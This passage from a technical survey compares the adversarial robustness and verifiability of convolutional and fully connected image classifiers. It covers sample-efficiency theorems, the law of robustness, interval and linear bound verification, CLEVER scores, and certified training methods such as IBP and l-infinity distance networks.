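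The convolutional network has one convolutional layer followed by global average pooling. Its similarity function is the average of the fully connected network's similarity function over all pairs of patches, one from $z$ and one from $x$. After the same cancellation, the score is proportional to the average of $z_i \cdot x_j$ over all patches $z_i$ and $x_j$, which is the dot product of the average patch of $z$ and the average patch of $x$. When patches wrap around at the edges, every pixel appears once in each position in a patch, so every entry of the average patch is the mean brightness of the image. The network therefore classifies $z$ by its mean brightness, as long as the mean brightness of $x$ isn't zero.

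The cancellation depends on a training set made of an image and its negative, so the proof doesn't extend to photographs.

### How many examples each network needs

These results all assume a fixed training set and compare distances from its examples. A network trained on a limited number of images must also classify new ones correctly, and theory strongly favours convolution for this.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) starts from a symmetry of fully connected networks. Suppose we rotate all training and test images in the same way in the $d$-dimensional space of pixel values, which mixes the pixels but preserves lengths and angles. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent from Gaussian random weights is as likely to make any given set of predictions as before. Its training does not depend on which pixels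 are neighbours, or even on using individual pixels as the coordinates. If it can learn a task from some number of examples, it can learn every rotated version from the same number, and some tasks have a great many distinct rotated versions.

Their first example is the dot task, but the dot can now appear at any of $d$ positions. Because of the symmetry, the prediction for a new image depends only on its dot products with the training images. If no training image has the dot in the same position, all these products are zero, whether the dot is white or black, so the network can't do better than chance. With fewer than $d/2$ examples (up to 391 for 784 pixels), more than half the positions are new, and the error is at least 25%. An infinitely wide shift-invariant network needs only one training image with a white dot and one with a black dot, because it then sorts all images by brightness.

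The main theorem proves a larger gap. The inputs are lists of $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label says whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. Any fully connected network trained in the way described needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, while a suitable two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't grow with $d$. The $d^2$ comes from the rotated versions of the task, because a rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters and each label provides at most one bit of information about them.

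Adam, a popular training method that scales the step for each weight separately, doesn't have the rotation symmetry. But fully connected networks trained with it still treat all orderings of the pixels alike, and Li and colleagues show that this is enough to produce a smaller gap in the number of examples the two kinds of network need. The task is to distinguish two adjacent white pixels on a strip from two white pixels with one black pixel between them. With 784 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 78 examples to reach an average error of 25%. A convolutional network trained on 9 examples makes no errors, with 99% probability.

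These theorems compare complete convolutional networks with fully connected ones. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separate the effects of those two properties. Their images consist of $k$ patches of $s$ pixels. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern of norm 1, multiplied by the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Random noise is added to the whole image. The networks have one hidden layer with $k$ units. In the convolutional and locally connected networks, each unit takes one patch as input. The table omits constants, logarithms and a factor for the noise level. Its last column uses a 28 by 28 image cut into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

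| Network | Locality | Weight sharing | Examples needed | $k = 49$, $s = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | no | at least $k^2 s$ | 38,416 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | between $ks$ and $k(k+s)$ | 784 to 3,185 |
| Convolutional | yes | yes | at most $k + s$ | 65 |

A fully connected network needs a factor of $k$ more samples to locate the patches and another factor of $k$ to learn the pattern separately in each one. Locality removes the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second. In Neyshabur's CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, weight sharing contributed little to accuracy. Weight sharing helps most when the pattern is equally likely to be in any patch, as it is in the artificial task.

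### From fewer examples to more robustness

Robust learning appears to need more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model of the data, whatever the network or training algorithm, and found a similar gap on standard image datasets. For a mixture of Gaussian distributions under $\ell_\infty$ attack, the gap in data needed is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$, as *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) recounts. This suggests, but does not prove, that convolutional networks should end up more robust, because they get more out of the same data.

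Part of this argument is sound. A network that misclassifies a clean image is also wrong under attack, so the lower limits for fully connected networks apply to robust learning as well. But the argument also requires an upper limit on the number of examples that a convolutional network needs to become robust. Li and colleagues and Lahoti and colleagues give upper limits only for clean error. The result of Schmidt and colleagues doesn't provide an upper limit for robust learning, because it is a lower limit, and it applies to convolutional networks too.

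The task with a dot at any position shows that the missing step can fail. Suppose the training set contains both a white and a black dot at 392 of the 784 positions, and both networks have two layers and infinite width. The convolutional network classifies by total brightness, as before, so every image is 0.036 from the boundary. In the fully connected network, the nonlinear parts cancel again, and the score is the total brightness of the 392 positions in the training set. Dots at those positions are $1/\sqrt{392} = 0.051$ from the boundary. Dots elsewhere are exactly on it, and the network gets half of them right by guessing. On test images with dots at random positions, the true robust accuracies are:

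| $\ell_2$ radius | 0 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fully connected | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Convolution improves robustness at a radius of 0.03 but reduces it at 0.045. After training on all 784 dot positions, the fully connected network also classifies by total brightness, which makes it identical to the convolutional one. Extra data does not help the convolutional network, because it processes a dot the same way in every position. The closest images of opposite classes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so assigning each image to the class of the nearest dot image would give a distance of 0.71, far more than either network achieves.

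A fully shift-invariant convolutional network can represent a much more robust classifier for this task than the one that training selects in the infinitely wide network. In the networks that Lahoti and colleagues study, each unit ignores responses weaker than a threshold $b$ and reduces stronger ones by $b$. A convolutional network of this type with one-pixel patches, a weight of 1 and a threshold of $\tfrac12$ is fully shift invariant because it adds up the outputs for all pixels. Faint changes spread over the background have no effect on it, so an attacker has to change the dot itself by $\tfrac12$ to bring the score to zero, which is fourteen times the distance for the brightness classifier. Lahoti and colleagues don't calculate which threshold would make their network robust, or whether training would lead to it.

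### The cost of having few weights

A convolutional network learns from fewer examples partly because it has fewer weights to determine. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggests that having few weights may come at a price. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and that the labels are partly random. If it fits them more closely than is possible without fitting the random part, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

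$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ weights are typically enough to fit $n$ labels, but a smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$, requires about $nd$ weights.

The proof starts with a single fixed function. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians, which implies that a function with a small Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ takes almost the same value at nearly all inputs. Such a function matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is therefore tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/\Lambda^2$, and rearranging this bound gives the law.

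Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight once and don't count connections fixed at zero. The convolutional layer in the first section had 800 weights, and a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs had 19.7 million. If two whole networks differed by that ratio, their law's lower limit on the Lipschitz constant would be 157 times as high for the convolutional one. For networks with the same number of units, the law therefore allows a fully connected network to be smoother than a convolutional one.

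Training doesn't necessarily use this room. The law sets only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a network with many weights can be far above it. Adding filters to a convolutional network can also lower its minimum. The law gives the same minimum for convolutional and fully connected networks with equal numbers of weights, so it can't explain why the equal-sized networks in the padding experiment differ in robustness. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from any real image.

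Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and kept improving up to about 3 million. If the effective dimension of the images is estimated at 15 to 150, instead of 784, the law would require 1 to 10 million weights. Similar reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion weights for ImageNet, while the networks being trained for robustness in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the comparison highly speculative, in part because the experiments measured $\ell_\infty$ robustness on test images, while the law concerns $\ell_2$ robustness on training images.

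*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* later extended the theorem by removing its assumption of isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, such as networks with several outputs, and rederives the original rate with explicit constants. Those constants allow the limit to be calculated for a particular network. For the fully connected MNIST network in the DeepFool study, with 0.47 million weights and all 784 pixels counted as dimensions, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.01 even under favourable assumptions. A network with a hundredth as many weights would have a limit ten times as high, still less than 0.1. With images scaled to a length of about 1, any network whose score changes from −1 to 1 between two images has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1, so the proven limit has no practical effect in either case.

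## Certifying networks that were trained in the ordinary way

Theory provides little information about how robust a particular trained network is on a particular image. A verifier can provide some by proving that no perturbation within a given radius changes the network's prediction. Most of the networks in this section were trained in the ordinary way, with nothing added to make certification easier.

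Convolutional networks could be more robust than fully connected ones, have larger provable radii, or take less time to verify, and any of these can be true without the others. There is good evidence that convolution speeds up proofs, but only compared with treating the same network as fully connected. Which kind of network has the larger provable radius depends on the norm and the verifier, and the proofs don't show which kind is more robust.

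### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries a lower and an upper bound for each unit through the network. If input $i$ can move by up to $r_i$ in either direction, a weighted sum can move by up to $\sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. If the lowest possible score of the top class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the answer can't change.

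Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that these bounds are exact for the first layer, because each pixel can change independently of the others. The bounds start to lose precision in the second layer. Suppose two neighbouring units compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2 + x_3$, and a unit in the next layer subtracts the second sum from the first. If each pixel can change by $\varepsilon$, each sum can change by $2\varepsilon$, so the interval bounds allow the difference to change by $4\varepsilon$. But $x_2$ cancels, leaving $x_1 - x_3$, which can change by only $2\varepsilon$. The interval bounds are too wide because they in effect allow $x_2$ to be high in one sum and low in the other at the same time.

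Fully connected layers lose precision in the same way, since all their units share all their inputs. The loss grows with the number of routes from a pixel to a later unit. With random weights, the true effects of $n$ routes partly cancel, so their sum is of order $\sqrt{n}$, whereas interval bounds add their absolute values, which gives a sum of order $n$. If we ignore the ReLUs, a fully connected hidden layer of $n$ units makes the next layer's ranges too wide by a factor of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or 3.6 for 20 units and 18 for 500.

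With two layers of 3 by 3 filters, a pixel can reach a second-layer unit through at most nine positions in each feature map. A similar calculation gives a factor of about $1.5\sqrt{c}$ for $c$ filters in the first layer, or 3.4 for 5 filters and 12 for 64. Small windows therefore make the bounds somewhat tighter, but adding filters loosens them again. The errors also compound from layer to layer, so interval bounds are rarely tight enough to prove anything useful about a deep network unless it was trained to keep them narrow.

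### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation bounds each unit with a formula in the pixels instead of two numbers. In the example above, the formulas are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2 + x_3$, and subtracting them cancels $x_2$. Only the nonlinear units need an approximation.

Let $z$ be the input of a ReLU, with a range from $l$ to $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is always on and outputs $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and outputs zero. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. An unstable unit can switch on or off within the radius, so the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines:

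$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The slope $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and is furthest above it at $z = 0$, where the gap is $-lu/(u-l)$. For a range from −3 to 1, this gap is 0.75.

These gaps can be enough to prevent a proof. Suppose an image has one pixel $x$, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and the margin is

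$$0.5 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$$

The last two terms always cancel, so the true margin is 0.5. Interval bounds only guarantee a margin of at least −1.5, because they allow the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 2. Linear bounds with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ give $0.5 + x - (x + 1) = -0.5$, which is tighter but still doesn't prove that the answer is safe.

### Splitting units into cases

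The verifier can complete this proof by splitting it into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, both units are on and the margin is $0.5 + 2x - 2x = 0.5$. If $x \le 0$, both are off and the margin is again 0.5. Within each case every unit is stable, so the linear formulas are exact.

Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so $N$ unstable units can produce $2^N$ cases. A complete verifier considers all the cases it needs, so with enough time it either proves an image safe or finds an adversarial example. With a time limit, it leaves some images undecided.

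Tjeng and colleagues expressed the cases as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a variable $a$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - a)$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. If $a$ may take any value from 0 to 1, the conditions describe the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, so the linear relaxation is the same problem without the requirement that $a$ be a whole number.

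This method gave the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. It found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists within that radius for the rest, so the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy were both 95.62%.

Current verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifier α,β-CROWN won the competition. It adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent to tighten the linear bounds and splits units when the bounds are not tight enough. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming.

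Eleven teams submitted tools, up from the eight reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The scores can be used to rank verifiers, since every tool gets the same problems, but not architectures, because the problems differ in their properties and time limits as well as their networks.

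### How architecture affects the work

A convolutional layer has few weights but many units. The 800-weight layer from the first section has 25,088 outputs, each with its own ReLU, while a fully connected layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 ReLUs. Size is still a problem for new verifiers. *FocusBranch* (2026) certifies networks against attacks that change only a few pixels. For its largest network, it reports bounds so loose that the proofs relied heavily on mixed-integer programming even when the attacker could change just three pixels.

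The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs because a large fraction of them were stable within the radius. One of their MNIST networks had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, which makes about 4,800 ReLUs if each convolution halves the width of the image. At a radius of 0.1, the solver examined an average of 1.9 cases per image and needed no search for at least half of the images.

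When they instead computed the units' ranges over all possible images and applied the radius only afterwards, the average rose to 650 cases and the time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. This network had received certified training, which optimises a provable bound, so an ordinarily trained network of the same design would probably have more unstable units.

Deeper networks are harder to verify because errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which makes more units unstable. Average pooling is linear, so it needs no approximation, but max pooling may require a separate case for every entry that could be the largest.

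Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, measured how much verification time different types of layer take. An ImageStar describes a set of images as a central image plus weighted combinations of other images, with linear constraints on the weights. To pass the set through a convolutional, fully connected or average pooling layer, the verifier applies the layer to each of these images, and the result is exact. In VGG19, a large convolutional network for ImageNet, this step was fast for convolutional and fully connected layers. The 18 ReLU layers and 5 max-pooling layers took most of the time.

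The VGG19 proofs covered extremely small sets of images. Each set was a segment of the line from a photograph to an adversarial example found by DeepFool, at most a five-millionth of the line's length. Tran and colleagues concluded that the size of the input set affects verification more than anything else.

### Faster proofs from local connections

The CNN-Cert verifier works on convolutions directly. When Boopathy and colleagues apply linear bounds to a ReLU layer followed by a convolution, the resulting formula has the same small windows as the convolution. Its weights aren't shared, because the slopes of the bounds depend on each unit's range, which varies across the image. The formula describes a locally connected layer, so CNN-Cert's efficiency comes from locality, not weight sharing.

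The windows grow as the calculation works back from the output to the image. For $m$ layers with $n$ filters of $k$ by $k$ pixels each, on an image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, Boopathy and colleagues give the cost of each approach up to a constant factor:

$$\text{CNN-Cert: } r^2 m^6 k^4 n^3 \qquad\qquad \text{equivalent fully connected network: } r^6 m^2 n^3$$

The second computation is $(r/mk)^4$ times as large as the first. For MNIST images and 3 by 3 filters, this ratio falls from 474 for two layers to 1.9 for eight. By the eighth layer, each unit's window covers more than half the width of the image, so little locality remains to exploit.

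The measured gains also tended to decrease with depth, but much less steeply than this ratio. CNN-Cert was 12 to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier for fully connected networks, on MNIST networks with two or three layers and five filters per layer, and 3 to 9 times faster with eight layers. It was also up to 11 times faster than CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version of Fast-Lin that skips the zeros in the weight matrices. CNN-Cert was at most 1.6 times faster than this version on the eight-layer network with five filters, and ran at about 0.6 times its speed with 20 filters.

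Faster proofs don't by themselves give larger radii. When CNN-Cert used the same ReLU bounds as Fast-Lin, it certified the same $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0406 on a four-layer network. The radius increased to 0.0491 when CNN-Cert adapted the slopes of the bounds to each unit, an improvement that doesn't depend on convolution.

The speed-ups also compare two ways of verifying the same convolutional network, so they don't show that this network is faster to verify than a fully connected one trained for the same task, which may have far fewer units. According to the two formulas, verifying two convolutional layers with five filters each takes about as much work as verifying two fully connected layers of 500 units, but this estimate is rough because the formulas omit constants.

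Locality can also reduce the computation an exact verifier needs. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) describes CNN-Abs, which selects a late convolutional or pooling layer and computes bounds for its units. It then cuts the connections into these units and lets them take any values within the bounds. Earlier units that no longer influence the output can be deleted.

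CNN-Abs cuts connections in a network to give the verifier a smaller one to check. In a convolutional network, cutting off a unit also removes the earlier units that feed only that unit. In a fully connected network, every earlier unit also feeds all the other units in the next layer, so cutting off a few units removes hardly anything else. If the smaller network is safe, the original is too. If the verifier finds an adversarial example that doesn't work on the original network, CNN-Abs restores some of the connections and tries again.

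Ostrovsky and colleagues compared CNN-Abs with its underlying verifier, Marabou, on three MNIST networks. On the problems both solved, CNN-Abs took 15.7% less time on average. It also proved 61 cases on which Marabou timed out. When an adversarial example existed, however, CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network and saved no time.

Ostrovsky and colleagues noted in 2022 that verifiers still typically treated convolutional networks as fully connected ones. The best tools no longer do this. α,β-CROWN, for example, works on convolutional layers directly and runs on graphics processors.

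### Provable radii on the same data

Boopathy and colleagues also certified fully connected networks on MNIST, which allows a direct comparison of radii. The table gives the average radius that CNN-Cert certified and the average size of the smallest perturbation that an attack found. Layer counts include the output layer.

| Network | $\ell_\infty$: certified | $\ell_\infty$: attack | $\ell_2$: certified | $\ell_2$: attack |
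|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 0.037 | 0.087 | 0.79 | 1.90 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.65 | 2.31 |
| Convolutional, 2 layers, 5 filters | 0.042 | 0.115 | 0.16 | 2.61 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.049 | 0.149 | 0.18 | 3.14 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers, 20 filters | 0.034 | 0.149 | 0.12 | 3.02 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.015 | 0.171 | 0.05 | 2.43 |
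| LeNet | 0.012 | 0.171 | 0.07 | 5.13 |
| LeNet without pooling | 0.027 | 0.124 | 0.21 | 3.78 |

In $\ell_\infty$, the small convolutional networks have slightly larger certified radii than the fully connected ones, while the larger convolutional networks mostly have smaller radii. In $\ell_2$, the certified radii of the fully connected networks are at least three times as large as those of any convolutional network. In both norms, however, attacks need a larger perturbation to succeed against any of the convolutional networks than against either fully connected one.

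The true average distance for each network lies between its two figures. The interval for the two-layer fully connected network in $\ell_2$, from 0.79 to 1.90, lies inside the interval for every convolutional network in the table, so these results don't show which is more robust. For the same fully connected network in $\ell_\infty$, a complete verifier found an exact average of 0.083, close to the attack's figure. If the attacks were equally accurate on the convolutional networks, those networks would be more robust, but nobody proved that the attacks were that accurate.

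One certificate in the study does exceed this exact value. An eight-layer convolutional network with sigmoid functions instead of ReLUs had a certified $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0841, compared with 0.0830 for the fully connected network. The difference is tiny, and most of the averages cover only ten images, each with one target class for the attacker to reach. The fully connected networks also had only 20 units per layer, while the smallest convolutional network had 3,380 units.

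The large gap between the certified radii in $\ell_2$ probably comes mainly from the verifier. For a unit with nine equal weights, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius $\varepsilon$ changes all nine inputs by $\varepsilon$, and an $\ell_2$ perturbation needs a radius of $3\varepsilon$ to have the same effect. With 784 equal weights, it needs a radius of $28\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ perturbation can therefore make convolutional units unstable at a much smaller radius than fully connected ones.

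The verifier works out each unit's range separately, so its approximations for the ReLUs allow for a perturbation that puts its full length into every window at once, which no real perturbation can do. The ratios between the two norms in the table fit this explanation. CNN-Cert's radius is 21 times as large in $\ell_2$ as in $\ell_\infty$ for the two-layer fully connected network, but only 3.8 times for the two-layer convolutional network. For the attacks, the ratios are 22 and 23, so the networks themselves don't differ in this way.

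Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants avoids this error, because a layer's constant accounts for all the windows sharing one perturbation. This crude bound certified an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.26 for the two-layer convolutional network, more than CNN-Cert's 0.16. For a network with eight layers and 20 filters, it certified only 0.0002. The bound is useful for deep networks only if their design keeps the constants small, as in 1-Lipschitz networks.

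Certified radii are also a poor guide to which convolutional network is more robust. Increasing the number of filters in the four-layer network from 5 to 20 reduced the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius by about 30%, but the size of the perturbation the attack needed didn't change. LeNet's certified radius was more than twice as large without pooling as with it, although the attack needed a smaller perturbation. Larger networks and pooling require the verifier to approximate more, which can lower the provable radius even when the true distance to an adversarial example stays the same or increases.

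Two verifiers can rank the same networks in opposite orders. In an experiment by Tran and colleagues, an attacker could darken the brightest pixels of 100 MNIST images to almost black. In the most difficult setting, ImageStar proved 71% of the images safe for a small convolutional network and 88% for a medium one. An earlier polytope method proved 65% safe for the small network but only 38% for the medium one. Tran and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may be more robust, but these percentages are all lower bounds, so the true figure could be higher for the small network than for the medium one.

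The same uncertainty affects fully connected networks. *VNN* (2023) gives results for an MNIST network with two layers of 50 units. At the middle of five perturbation sizes, one verifier proved 22.5% of the images safe and another proved 41%. Optimising the network to make verification easier raised these figures to 75.5% and 79.5%. Some of this increase may be a real gain in robustness, but the two verifiers' results on the original network differ by almost a factor of two even though they tested the same network. That gap is much larger than the $\ell_\infty$ differences between the small convolutional and fully connected networks in the table.

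The CNN-Cert radii date from 2018, and a current verifier that splits unstable units would probably prove larger ones. The networks' ranking could also change, since a convolutional network with loose bounds has more room for improvement than a small fully connected network whose bounds are already fairly tight.

### CLEVER scores are estimates

Some robustness comparisons use CLEVER, a score that looks like a certified radius but carries no guarantee. Like the estimate in the first section, it divides the margin by the size of the gradient, but it uses the largest gradient near the image instead of the gradient at the image. If that maximum were known, the result would be a valid lower bound on the distance to the boundary. CLEVER estimates the maximum from gradients at randomly sampled points, using a statistical method for extreme values. If the sample misses a steep region, the score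 can be too high.

The results of Boopathy and colleagues show that a CLEVER score can be too high to be a valid lower bound. For a small residual network on MNIST, the average score in $\ell_2$ was 0.70, but an attack fooled the network with perturbations of average length 0.29. A valid lower bound can't be larger than a successful perturbation, so the score must have been too high for at least one image.

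The score can also be too low. In $\ell_\infty$, CLEVER scored the two-layer fully connected network at 0.053, well below the exact distance of 0.083. It scored LeNet without pooling at 0.126, slightly above the 0.124 at which the attack succeeded. CLEVER therefore makes LeNet look 2.4 times as robust as the fully connected network, but the true ratio is at most 1.5 if both averages cover the same images.

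## Training for l-infinity certificates: convolutional networks against fully connected distance networks

A verifier can prove much more about a network that was trained to be verifiable. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the two designs with the best results are a convolutional ReLU network trained partly on interval bounds and a fully connected network whose units measure the distance between their inputs and a stored pattern instead of adding the inputs up. In comparisons published up to June 2026, the convolutional design has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and the fully connected design has the highest at 8/255. Convolution is therefore not necessary for good certificates, but the results don't show that full connection helps, because the two designs also use different units.

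### Training on interval bounds

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any perturbation within the radius can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training has to use an estimate. Adversarial training uses the loss at a perturbation an attack finds. This is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the resulting networks resist attacks well but are very hard to certify.

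In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Alessandro De Palma (not the De Palma of the random-network theorems) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a radius of 2/255. The network was 73.3% accurate under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For a network trained the same way at 8/255, the verifier certified none of them.

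Certified training uses an upper bound instead. In IBP training, each step uses interval bounds to find the smallest lead that the correct class could have over each other class. It then computes the usual loss as if the leads had those values. With two classes and a lead of $m$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

Suppose no perturbation can bring the lead below 1, but the interval bounds only guarantee that it stays at or above −3. The worst-case loss is then 0.31, while the IBP loss is 3.05. Training can reduce the IBP loss by making the network more robust or by making the interval bounds tighter, so it favours networks that are easy to certify.

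Wide intervals make this loss hard to minimise at first, so the radius usually starts at zero and grows to its target during training. Shi and colleagues improved the method in 2021 by using batch normalisation and initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too quickly from layer to layer. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 rose from 29.2% to 35.0%.

Linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds, so they prove more about a finished network, but training on them usually gives worse results. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimize by gradient descent. CROWN-IBP, which mixes the two kinds of bound, certified 33.4% at 8/255.

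### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of clean accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, reduced this cost by combining the attack's lower bound with the interval upper bound. Let $m_A$ be the lead under attack and $m_I$ the smallest lead that the interval bounds allow. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance in each of three losses:

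$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CC-IBP:}\quad & \mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\,m_A + \alpha\, m_I\big)\\
\text{MTL-IBP:}\quad & (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(m_A) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m_I)\\
\text{Exp-IBP:}\quad & \mathcal{L}(m_A)^{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(m_I)^{\alpha}
\end{aligned}$$

All three losses equal the adversarial loss when $\alpha$ is 0 and the IBP loss when $\alpha$ is 1. In the example above, if the attack finds the worst perturbation and $\alpha$ is one half, they are 1.31, 1.68 and 0.98. None of them is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier provides the certificates after training.

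The best balance depends on the radius. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best $\alpha$ was about 0.01 at 2/255 and about 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, the verifier can settle many images by splitting units into cases, so training needs to put only a little weight on tight intervals. Splitting is less effective at the larger radius. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues also found that the loss that approximates the worst case most closely often doesn't produce the best networks.

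The gain over IBP was large at 2/255, where CC-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 63.8% and a clean accuracy of 80.1%. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.4%, barely above the 35.0% for IBP alone, although its clean accuracy of 53.4% was over four percentage points higher. These figures may slightly overestimate accuracy on new images because the researchers chose their settings using the test images, as is common in this field.

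Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the network being certified. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the network to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. Over six runs at 2/255, it raised mean certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, but at 8/255 it made no clear difference. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) instead train the network to give a perturbed image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Their method, AD-CERT, combines this objective with the IBP loss and reached 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255.

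### Units that measure distance

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) takes a different approach, in which the certificate follows from the design of each unit. The unit stores a pattern $w$ and returns the largest difference between this pattern and its inputs, plus a constant:

$$y = \|x - w\|_\infty + b = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b$$

If the inputs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and the stored pattern $w$ is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and the unit returns the largest, 0.6, plus $b$. When every input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, every difference changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the largest one. The unit is therefore 1-Lipschitz in $\ell_\infty$ for any values of $w$. An ordinary unit has this property only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1.

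A whole network of these units is also 1-Lipschitz, because no layer can enlarge the biggest change in its inputs. The margin certificate from the first section therefore applies, with 2 in place of $\sqrt{2}$ by Brau and colleagues' general formula for any $\ell_p$ norm, so an answer with a margin of $m$ is safe within a radius of $m/2$. A certificate at 8/255 requires a margin of about 0.063, and checking it takes one run of the network.

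The distance networks in this literature are fully connected, since each unit stores a number for every unit in the previous layer. The best versions in the 2021 paper had a small ordinary network on top of the distance layers. They reached a certified accuracy of 93.1% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 (clean accuracy 98.6%) and 35.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (clean accuracy 50.8%).

### What weighted sums cannot do

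One could also build a 1-Lipschitz network from ordinary units by keeping the sum of each unit's absolute weights at or below 1. Networks like this had performed poorly in $\ell_\infty$, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason. Its theorem covers "standard Lipschitz networks", in which each layer computes weighted sums with this limit on the weights, then applies a 1-Lipschitz function, such as the ReLU, to each unit separately.

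The theorem concerns symmetric Boolean functions, which take $d$ inputs that are each 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1 depending only on how many inputs are 1. Examples are OR (is any input 1?), AND (are they all 1?) and majority. For every such function that isn't constant, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can achieve a certified radius greater than

$$\frac{1}{2d}$$

But any two different binary inputs are exactly 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can be 1-Lipschitz and have a certified radius of $\tfrac12$ on the same data.

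A short argument gives the limit for OR, which is 0 on an all-black image and 1 on each of the $d$ images with a single white pixel. For each unit, the argument sums the $d$ absolute differences between its value on these images and its value on the black image. This total is 1 for an input pixel, because only one of the images changes that pixel. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 can't have a larger total than the largest total among its inputs, and a ReLU can't increase the total.

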